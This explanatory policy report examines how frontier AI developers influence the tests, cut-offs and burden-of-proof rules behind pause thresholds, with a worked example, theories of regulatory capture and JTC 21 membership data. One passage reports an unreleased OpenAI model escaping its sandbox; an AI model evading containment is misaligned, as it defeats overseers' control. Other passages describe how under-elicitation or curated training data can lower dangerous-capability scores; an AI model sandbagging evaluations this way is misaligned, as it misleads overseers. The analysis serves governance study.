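# Developer influence over the technical standards that would define AI pause thresholds

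## What a pause threshold is and who writes the standards behind it

A pause threshold is a stated condition that, once met, obliges AI developers to halt or slow the training, internal use or release of their models. It applies to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, researchers, employees of these companies and lately some of their chief executives have argued that developers may at some point need to slow down or stop, because a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large-scale cyberattacks or escape human control. Any such proposal needs a measurable trigger, so somebody has to choose what to measure, design the test and decide which result is bad enough to require a pause.

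AI developers have mostly written the tests that would determine when they have to stop, because they have the models, the computing power and many of the people who know how to test a model. When the first thresholds appeared in 2023, hardly anyone else could have written them. But a developer that writes its own test gains some control over when, or whether, it has to stop. How much depends on which parts of the test it writes and who can overrule it.

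### Risk, capability and compute

A *risk threshold* limits harm directly, by stating how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

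A *capability threshold* is defined by what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, pairs particular capabilities with the safety measures required for models that have them.

A *compute threshold* is a limit on the number of operations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and imposes stricter duties on the company that developed it.

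Training compute is easy to measure. Anyone with the training records can count the operations, and a developer can forecast the count before a run begins, but the count is a poor guide to how dangerous the finished model is. People care most about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than compute. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter. They want companies to set risk thresholds, use these to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

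Whoever converts a risk threshold into a capability threshold has a good deal of discretion. Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator will tolerate one extra successful biological attack per thousand years from a given model, or 0.001 per year. If ten groups attempt such an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 10, or one hundredth of a percentage point. If only one group does, the permitted rise is ten times larger. Nobody knows the number of groups well, so whoever estimates it can move the capability threshold by a factor of ten without changing the regulator's risk limit.

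Koessler and colleagues see part of this problem. They warn that a risk threshold may give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, and they consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is acceptable. They also encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds right away. That is sensible if the alternative is no threshold at all, but it means companies will draft the first thresholds, and any later regulator will probably start from those.

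### From a feared harm to a halt

Several steps lie between a feared harm and an order to stop, and somebody has to write each one. The steps are easiest to follow through one example.

The first is a threat scenario, which describes who does what with the model and how that leads to harm. One example is a person without laboratory training using a model to make a known pathogen. The scenario determines what testers will look for, so if it covers only novices, a model that greatly speeds up a trained virologist's work may pass.

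Next comes the capability threshold, which describes the worrying ability in words, such as "substantial help to a novice". The usual way to test whether a model has reached it is a dangerous-capability evaluation. For this scenario, that might be a set of questions about laboratory protocols, or a trial in which some novices work with the model and others with only a search engine. *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, says that developers, outside groups such as ARC Evals (now called METR), academic centres, or some combination of these could write such tests. It adds that whoever writes a test need not run it. For example, an outside group could write the evaluation and the developer could run it on its own model.

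Testers also have to choose how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. A model that fails a task on a single attempt may succeed when it has software tools and a hundred attempts. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the testers made little effort to draw out its ability.

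A pause threshold also needs a cut-off, the score at which a result counts as crossing it. Alaga and Schuett call this one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme. They want the bar to be very high because a pause is so intrusive. But they also want to avoid false negatives, in which a dangerous model doesn't trigger a pause, because the pause is meant to prevent severe harm. They do not say what score would balance these aims.

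Because test results are uncertain, there must also be a burden of proof, a rule on whether danger or safety has to be shown. For example, a model might score 48, give or take 5, when the cut-off for a pause is 50. The developer could continue if testers had to show that the model was dangerous, but would have to stop if it had to show that the model was safe. Since the same data can support either outcome, this rule is at least as important as the score, though it gets much less attention.

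Finally, a chief executive, a board, an auditor or a regulator decides that the model has crossed the threshold, and some activity stops. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe, the developer pauses further training of the model that failed and of similar models, withholds them from release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research. Again, "similar" and "related" are undefined, as is the safety level at which work may resume.

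A company can lose control of some of these steps and keep the others. For example, a legislature might set the level of acceptable risk by statute but leave the evaluation, the elicitation and the cut-off to the company. The public would then have formally set the threshold, but the company would keep much of the practical control.

### Who writes the texts, and how they gain force

Four kinds of organisation write the documents that give the details of these steps. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and Europe's CEN and CENELEC, work through committees with formal rules for drafting, comment and voting. Industry forums don't use this formal process. The main one for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in July 2023. It publishes practices that its members share.

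In a frontier safety framework, a single developer states its own capability thresholds and what it will do when a model meets them. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company remained free to choose its threshold and what to base it on. Koessler and colleagues report that a threshold could be based on model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

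Public institutes are the fourth kind. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the United States has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes a centre for AI. On the evidence up to 2024, they had not supplied numerical limits and had left companies to choose their own. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that companies define their "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues found little guidance in it on how to define or use them. They found only high-level guidance in a British government paper on the same subject.

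None of these documents is legally binding on its own, but the law can give them legal effect. In the EU, a standard from CEN-CENELEC becomes a *harmonised standard* once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way, which takes time and legal help. Until a harmonised standard exists for the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act lets their developers rely on a *code of practice*, and the European Commission published one in July 2025. Statutes can also refer to outside documents. A 2025 Texas AI law, for example, counts substantial compliance with NIST guidance towards a company's defence.

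California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. The law covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and takes account of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

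SB 53 gives legal force to company thresholds but still lets companies write them. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but it can also rewrite an inconvenient threshold if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it specifies no test, no cut-off and no point at which training must stop. The law is still stronger than a voluntary promise because companies must make their changes in public and defend them, though it is unclear whether the risk of embarrassment will lead any of them to keep a strict threshold.

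### Where pause proposals stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no law or agreement in force sets a binding collective pause threshold, meaning a stated measurement level at which frontier developers as a group must stop. The EU's 10²⁵ figure is binding, but a developer that passes it takes on duties and may continue training. Governments can act against single models. The AI Act allows the Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In the United States, according to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. These powers apply to particular products, and developers cannot tell from them in advance which result would make them stop.

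The 2023 scheme by Alaga and Schuett ties a collective pause to test results. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put safety precautions in place, and work resumes once certain safety thresholds are reached. The scheme has four versions, which differ in what would make a developer comply. Since Alaga and Schuett do not set the danger threshold, the right-hand column below is inferred from who would hold the power in each version.

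| Version | What makes a developer pause | Who would set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer, for itself |
| Collective agreement | A promise among the participating developers | Those developers jointly |
| Shared auditor | Agreements with one auditor that tests several developers' models | The auditor and the developers, when they negotiate terms |
| Legal duty | Statute | Legislators or a regulator |

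The second version may breach antitrust law, because it requires rival companies to agree to hold back their products. Alaga and Schuett regard this as one of the main obstacles to the idea. Involving a third party could reduce the legal risk, which gives developers a reason to hand over part of the job. Pausing has broad support in principle. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought that AI companies should pause development on detecting "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but nearly all of the dispute is over what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous.

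Three years later, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement proposes no threshold and does not specify who should set one. The government's "support" could mean writing the standards or paying someone else to write them. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

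In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out a three-step plan. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access comparable to an employee's. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step would produce a threshold, and the companies would do the coordinating. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging, which is why the plan involves government support. He also says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within a day, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had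 come out against slowing down two days before.

The most direct attack on the plan, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), concerns its authorship. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that this makes little difference. In his view, Anthropic's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, the company will revise them when they get in its way, and letting an industry shape its own regulation is a mistake even when its leaders mean well. He relies on motive and on the record of other industries, particularly the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, and does not point to an AI threshold that a company has set too high. His argument gives a reason to expect problems, but it does not show that they have already occurred.

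On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is closer to self-regulation than to anything Karpf would want. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they would write any pause threshold that came out of those meetings. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"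 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as making industry self-regulation the official American response to a run of safety failures.

In October a confidential draft of a national bill by Anthropic reached the press. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the bill would have the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures match the definition of catastrophic risk that California had already put into SB 53. They set how severe the damage must be, but not how likely it must be or who has to show it. Those two questions would matter more in practice than whether the line is at 50 deaths or 100.

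*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, would further reduce companies' role in writing the standards. It outlines possible legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would guard against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and the fifth principle would pace the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains how the principles would work. Government agencies or third parties they license would test frontier models, and the government could block internal training runs as well as releases. Amodei had earlier suggested two methods of pacing, a limit on computing power for capabilities research and a set of capability thresholds. He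 now prefers the thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge of them, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Of all the developers' proposals, this one would give a public body the most power, which counts against the simplest version of Karpf's charge but does not refute it. An agency that can block a training run still needs a way to measure capability, and by early December OpenAI and Anthropic had each proposed their own. The speed limit also depends on a standard that someone must set. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei would like the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build the next one, and someone will have to decide what "significantly" means. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the capability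 thresholds in his scheme would hold back individual models that lack adequate safeguards while the field as a whole continued to advance.

The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Parekh notes that they name no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Under this plan, the developers would both set the threshold and judge whether they had met the conditions for raising it.

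Two companies have slowed down on their own, and each will decide when to speed up again. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company's November disclosure, as Parekh summarizes it, describes a pause in September. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It has also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a period that could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei calls these steps experiments and says that no incident prompted the delay.

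## Theory: how control of the measurement moves the date of a halt

A developer that controls the measurement may be able to delay a halt by months, even when someone else sets the threshold.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A government orders a developer to halt once its newest model can solve half the tasks on a test of dangerous capability. Testers who draw out everything the model can do get a score of 20% today, and this fully elicited score rises by 5 percentage points a month. After t months it is (20 + 5t)%, so it reaches the 50% threshold after 6 months.

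Now suppose the developer runs the test itself, with fewer attempts per task and poorer tools, and recovers only 80% of the full score. It records 50% only when the full score is 50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, which takes (62.5 − 20) ÷ 5 = 8.5 months. If the developer also persuades the government to set the cut-off at 60%, the full score has to reach 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75%, and the halt comes after 11 months. The developer could publish its score without falsifying anything, because the score would be accurate for the test it ran. An outsider would have to repeat the test with more effort to discover that the model could score higher.

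The burden of proof can move the date by as much, even with full elicitation and a 50% cut-off. Suppose the test has 50 tasks. A score on them only estimates how the model would do on all tasks of that kind, and the usual 95% interval around a score p, written as a fraction, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 50). If the developer must halt unless it can show that the model is safe, it stops when the top of this interval reaches 50%. This happens at a score of 36.6%, with a margin of 13.4 points, after 16.6 ÷ 5 = 3.3 months. If the developer must halt only once testers have shown that the model is dangerous, it continues until the bottom of the interval reaches 50%. This happens at a score of 63.4%, after 43.4 ÷ 5 = 8.7 months.

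The table lists these cases in order and adds one in which the developer gets its way on everything. In that case, the measured score has to reach 72.4% before its whole interval is above the 60% cut-off, and 72.4 ÷ 0.8 = 90.5.

| Elicitation | Cut-off | Burden of proof | Full score at the halt | Months until the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | Developer must show safety | 36.6% | 3.3 |
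| Full | 50% | None: the score alone decides | 50% | 6 |
| 80% | 50% | None: the score alone decides | 62.5% | 8.5 |
| Full | 50% | Testers must show danger | 63.4% | 8.7 |
| 80% | 60% | None: the score alone decides | 75% | 11 |
| 80% | 60% | Testers must show danger | 90.5% | 14.1 |

The length of the delay depends on how fast scores grow. If scores rose twice as fast, weak elicitation would delay the halt by 1.25 months instead of 2.5, but the model would still be at 62.5% when the halt came. The score at the halt is therefore a better guide to the danger than the date. Real scores jump when a new model arrives, so a small shortfall in elicitation may change nothing, or it may allow one more model before the halt.

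The burden of proof also affects whether a developer has any reason to pay for a good test. When testers must show danger, the halt comes at month 10 with a 20-task test and at month 7.4 with a 200-task test, so the developer benefits from a short, noisy test. When the developer must show safety, the halt comes after 2 months with 20 tasks and after 4.6 months with 200, so it benefits from the longer test.

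Developers have had room to do this in practice. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper on tests of general-purpose AI, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) report that prompting, extra training and added software can meaningfully change a model's results, and that no protocol governed how testers used or documented these techniques.

### Goodhart's law

So far the developer has changed only the test, but given time it can also change the model. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy. Once money or freedom depends on a number, people look for the easiest way to move it, which often leaves what it is meant to measure unchanged.

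In AI, the familiar version of the problem is an inflated score. Paskov and colleagues note that benchmarks may become less reliable over time because their questions leak into training data. Under a pause threshold, however, the developer gains from a low score. It could remove the laboratory protocols that the test covers from the training data and leave in others that are just as useful to an attacker, which would lower the score but hardly change the danger. If it removed the whole subject instead, the model would be safer and the threshold would have served its purpose. To tell these cases apart, an assessor needs questions that the developer has neither written nor seen.

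Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a risk threshold in advance can prevent motivated reasoning about what level of risk is acceptable. That seems right, because a company that has committed to a number cannot easily raise it once a model is finished. But the company still has an incentive to underestimate the risk, as Koessler and colleagues also acknowledge.

### Theories of regulatory capture

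Economists and lawyers have long studied whether companies use this kind of latitude. They usually call the problem regulatory capture, the process by which rules come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The main accounts of capture differ on how it happens, and they lead to different expectations about technical standards.

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that citizens vote rarely and on everything at once, and have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars. The industry has a great deal at stake, so it spends money on lobbying, campaign contributions and persuasion. If a politician refuses ten large industries, Stigler argued, all ten will back a more cooperative successor.

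Stigler's example of a technical standard is the weight limit for trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had one, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer and trucks therefore less of a threat, and where the roads were better. The last finding weakens his case a little, because heavy trucks damage poor roads, and a regulator who cared only about the public would also have set lower limits where roads were poor. A mostly admiring fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

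Stigler hypothesised that any industry with enough political power will try to keep new rivals out. For AI, this suggests that established developers will favour standards that newcomers find expensive to meet, such as a long series of tests that only a large safety team can run. The hypothesis fits pause thresholds less well, because a threshold stops the leading company first. A developer a year behind might be happy with a strict cut-off, at least until it catches up. Frontier developers may therefore agree less about where to put a pause threshold than oil refiners did about import quotas.

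A developer facing a halt would want a weaker rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term *corrosive capture* for cases where organised firms make regulation less strict, or less costly to themselves, than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. They think most complaints about capture in recent decades concern this kind, while the older theory of capture was about barriers to entry.

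Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how companies can dominate a regulator by sending it too much information. American agencies must by law consider everything they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing limits the length or detail of what people send. Companies with technical staff and lawyers send a great deal. Public-interest groups have to read it all to answer it, and they drop out when the cost exceeds what their donors will support. Most of the comments and threats of lawsuits the agency receives then come from the companies. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the companies are not trying to manipulate anything.

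On this account, the argument over a halt would shift to sampling settings and confidence intervals, which few outsiders can follow. Advocacy groups would struggle to raise money over whether a model should get ten attempts at a task or a hundred, yet in the worked example a choice like that moves the date of a halt by months. Wagner's mechanism depends on a legal duty to consider every submission, so it applies better to a future AI regulator than to an industry forum, which has no such duty. Outsiders may also have too little information about frontier models, a case Wagner covers by counting secrecy among the ways to raise other people's costs.

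Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, looks at how regulators form their beliefs and opens with a lawsuit decided by a definition. In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that late fees were a form of "interest". Under that definition Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Kwak concedes that there was a respectable argument for the rule, since freeing banks from fifty sets of fee restrictions might make credit cheaper. He asks why so many arguable decisions of this sort went the banks' way.

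His answer is that people more readily believe those they see as members of their own group, those of higher status and those they know socially. In the experiments he cites, people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. He also reports that 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Engstrom (2013) describes such theories as being about the "creeping colonization of ideas". For AI, the worry would be that test designers at companies, public institutes and non-profits have similar training and move among the same employers. If so, a cut-off could seem reasonable to all of them and still be too high.

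The theory's weakness is that almost any decision fits it. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than one possible explanation. Laboratory games played for small sums do not measure how much a bank supervisor's friendships affect a capital rule.

Stigler, Wagner and Kwak mostly write about public authorities, but technical standards often come from private committees, where there may be no regulator to capture. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, explain that for most industries in most countries, product standards come mainly from voluntary cooperation in private organisations. The main participants are the firms that make the product, followed by firms that buy it as an input. Consumer groups, unions and academics may take part, but non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented. World Trade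 Organization rules help such standards gain legal force by obliging member states to base laws that affect market access on international standards whenever possible.

A technical standard can hide a commercial purpose. In 1986 a Japanese safety association adopted a ski standard that no foreign manufacturer's skis met. The country's young ski industry had requested it, but the official reason was that Japanese snow was different.

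Büthe and Mattli treat such bodies as political, even though their debates are conducted in technical language. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) summarises their findings from surveys of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews. Influence went to those who learned early what was on the agenda and presented a common position. European interests therefore tended to win on product standards and American ones on financial rules. Frontier developers are well placed to do both. They know before anyone else what their next models can do, and so which tests are about to become awkward for them, and they can agree on a common position through an industry forum. However, the research mostly compares the industries of different countries, so it is better evidence of which companies win than of how much the public loses.

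### How to prove capture

These theories make it easy to see capture everywhere, and Carpenter and Moss think that many scholars have done so. The standard example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new commission that regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public demand for supervision while supervising almost entirely in name, and to come round to the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested person predicted the capture.

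They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that somebody could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

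Showing that the industry had a motive and benefited is not enough to prove the case. Even the regulation of American airlines, which they regard as probably the closest to a proven case, falls short on the last point.

In the worked example, suppose the government's first draft set a cut-off of 50% and its final text set one of 60%. The case for capture would be strong if the government's analysis supported the lower figure and the files contained submissions from the developer asking for the higher one with no new evidence about risk. Weak elicitation would be harder to prosecute, because someone would have to show that the company knew its model could score higher.

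The test is hard to apply when developers write the first draft. If the cut-off was 60% from the start, there is no visible shift, and the draft can only be compared with a guess at what an independent author would have written. This is the usual situation with frontier AI. Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict test may miss some cases, and it would miss more here than in the industries they had in mind. Failing to prove that an AI standard was captured is therefore weak evidence that the standard is sound.

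They also argue that capture comes in degrees. In *weak capture* the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and in *strong capture* it would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. A threshold that stops a model after 14 months, when it should have done so after 6, looks like weak capture, since a late halt is better than none. It would be something worse if legislators decided they didn't need a strict threshold because the lenient one existed. Olney hoped the railway commission would have roughly that effect.

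### The case for letting developers write the tests

A serious counterargument is that a standard written by anyone other than the developers would be worse, because developers have expertise and access to the models, have a sense of which tests are workable, and can act quickly.

Developers do have expertise, and the Regulatory Review's summary gives regulators' lack of expertise and resources as a reason governments hand rule-making to private bodies. But knowing how to get the most out of a model does not help with every step of setting a threshold. A virologist can judge better than a software engineer which laboratory steps would defeat a novice, and neither has special authority on how much risk the public should accept. The technical knowledge has also spread beyond developers. By late 2024, according to Paskov and colleagues, METR had published a common format for test tasks and Britain's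 AI institute had released software for running evaluations.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from the same shortage of expertise, which is that general law, such as liability for harm, usually serves better than new statutes. He argues that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they need to regulate a fast-moving technology, and that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He is probably right about the risk of capture, but his remedy does little for a pause, because courts award damages after the harm, and people want pause thresholds for harms that no company could pay for.

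Only the developer has an unreleased model and the records of its training, so no one else can test the model without the developer's cooperation. This is a weaker argument for letting developers control the measurement than it first appears, because it is a reason to require them to give outside evaluators access. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

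Workability is harder to judge. Developers know which tests take a week and which take three months, and an outsider could easily design one that nobody can run before a release. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards may do harm in a field that changes this quickly. However, a company may call a test workable because it seldom gets in the way. One partial remedy is to consult developers about a test's cost and duration but not about its cut-off. Paskov and colleagues would instead have a standing group of vetted independent researchers write the EU's evaluation standards and keep them current. That would provide the needed flexibility if the group could find enough qualified people who neither work for the developers nor hope to.

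The best argument for letting the developer set the standard is speed. In the worked example, suppose a public body would eventually choose full elicitation and a 50% cut-off, but would need a year to agree on them. The developer's more lenient standard, with 80% elicitation and a 60% cut-off, could take effect tomorrow and would stop the model after 11 months, a month before the public body's standard was ready. This argument assumes that the company obeys its own rule, and it supports only a temporary standard. If the public body starts from the company's text and keeps its cut-off, adopting the company's standard a year early will have done considerable harm.

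### Error, shared outlook and self-interest

Suppose an auditor finds that the developer in the example recovered only 80% of its model's score. The engineers may not have known a better way to prompt the model. They may have tested it the way everyone in the field does, so reviewers saw no problem. Or a manager may have realised that more effort would mean a halt and refused to pay for the extra work. In all three cases, the halt comes after 8.5 months. Carpenter and Moss would count the manager's decision as evidence of capture, but they would count the shared habit only if the industry had deliberately encouraged it.

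Paskov and colleagues describe a real test that fits all of these readings. Meta measured how readily its Llama 3 model complied with requests for harmful content, but its evaluations did not account for users removing the safeguards through further training, which is cheap. The score alone does not show whether this omission was an oversight, a habit of testing a product as its maker ships it, or a preference for a good result.

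A series of tests would reveal more. Honest mistakes about a cut-off should make it too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Self-interest should produce more leniency when a release is close or a rival is ahead, while a shared outlook should produce the same leniency even in people who have nothing to gain. Elicitation is an exception, because testers can fail to draw out an ability that a model has but cannot draw out one that it lacks. Unless test questions have leaked, honest mistakes in elicitation nearly always make a model look weaker than it is, so a run of low scores is poor evidence of bad faith.

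The remedies differ too. Better methods will correct an honest mistake, but they may not correct a shared outlook, because a second team with the same training will probably test in the same way. In that case the reviewers have to include people from outside the field. Where self-interest is the cause, someone else has to run the test or pay for it. Shifting the burden of proof is not enough on its own, because a developer that must show safety still gains from weak elicitation. Recovering only 80% of the score would delay its halt from 3.3 months to 5.2. The developer would also have to show that a determined outsider could not get much more out of the model.

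## Membership and drafting records: who sits on the bodies and what changed in the texts

The European committee JTC 21 (Joint Technical Committee 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, offers the fullest public evidence on who writes AI standards and how companies take part. The European Commission has asked it for standards on subjects like risk management, accuracy and human oversight for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software used in schools, workplaces and courts. JTC 21 does not write pause thresholds, and the request does not cover dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier models. Its records are still relevant because the EU might well turn to the committee if it ever wants a harmonised standard for those models.

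### Counting the seats

The best-known count of the committee comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying. The report found 143 people who claimed to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

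CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer the Observatory's request for one. The Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles. It could not confirm every claim of involvement, and it missed members who don't mention the work online. The share of consultants may be somewhat too high, because consultants have clients to attract and so have more reason than civil servants to mention the work online, though the Observatory sees no reason to assume that its method biased the result.

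More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most of the European firms had one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. The Observatory names nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so its count is better evidence about large technology companies than about frontier developers.

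Officials at first acknowledged, in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that industry was still the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. They said there were more than 200 registered experts but had no official breakdown.

A year later, however, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The figure came from a survey that JTC 21 itself ran in spring 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of the 195 eligible participants replied and that nobody can guarantee they were representative.

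The two counts may not conflict. The Commission did not define "independents", and if the word includes consultants, most of the gap disappears, because companies alone account for 38% of the members in the Observatory's sample and everybody else for 62%. The missing replies also matter. More than half of 146 could be as few as 74 people, and if all 49 who did not reply worked in industry, those 74 would be only 38% of the committee. It is safe to say that industry is the largest group, but whether it has a majority depends on how one classifies the consultants.

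Deloitte and EY each have several people on the committee, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so it is hard to tell from outside whom they speak for. Some of the Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. The sources were anonymous and the Observatory gives no example, so this remains an allegation.

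### How a seat turns into text

JTC 21 drafts standards in working groups, where individual experts try to reach consensus. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, vote on the finished drafts. Each body decides its position in a "mirror committee", which companies can join for a fee.

A multinational with branches in several countries can therefore join several of these committees, while a small firm joins one. One expert told the Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands at the same time and voiced very similar opinions, and that they all turned out to have the same line manager. In the few national membership lists that exist, the mix of members is much like JTC 21's. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit, more than half of the 89 members came from industry, including Google and Meta, and two came from civil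 society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry.

Most members do very little. An officer of one national committee estimated that twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, a company can influence a standard without a majority if it has one or two people with time to draft and a text to offer. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, to which companies submit their internal policies, and that those who already have a policy "can set the frame". Frontier developers would be in this position on any committee that wrote capability thresholds, since they all have their own frameworks.

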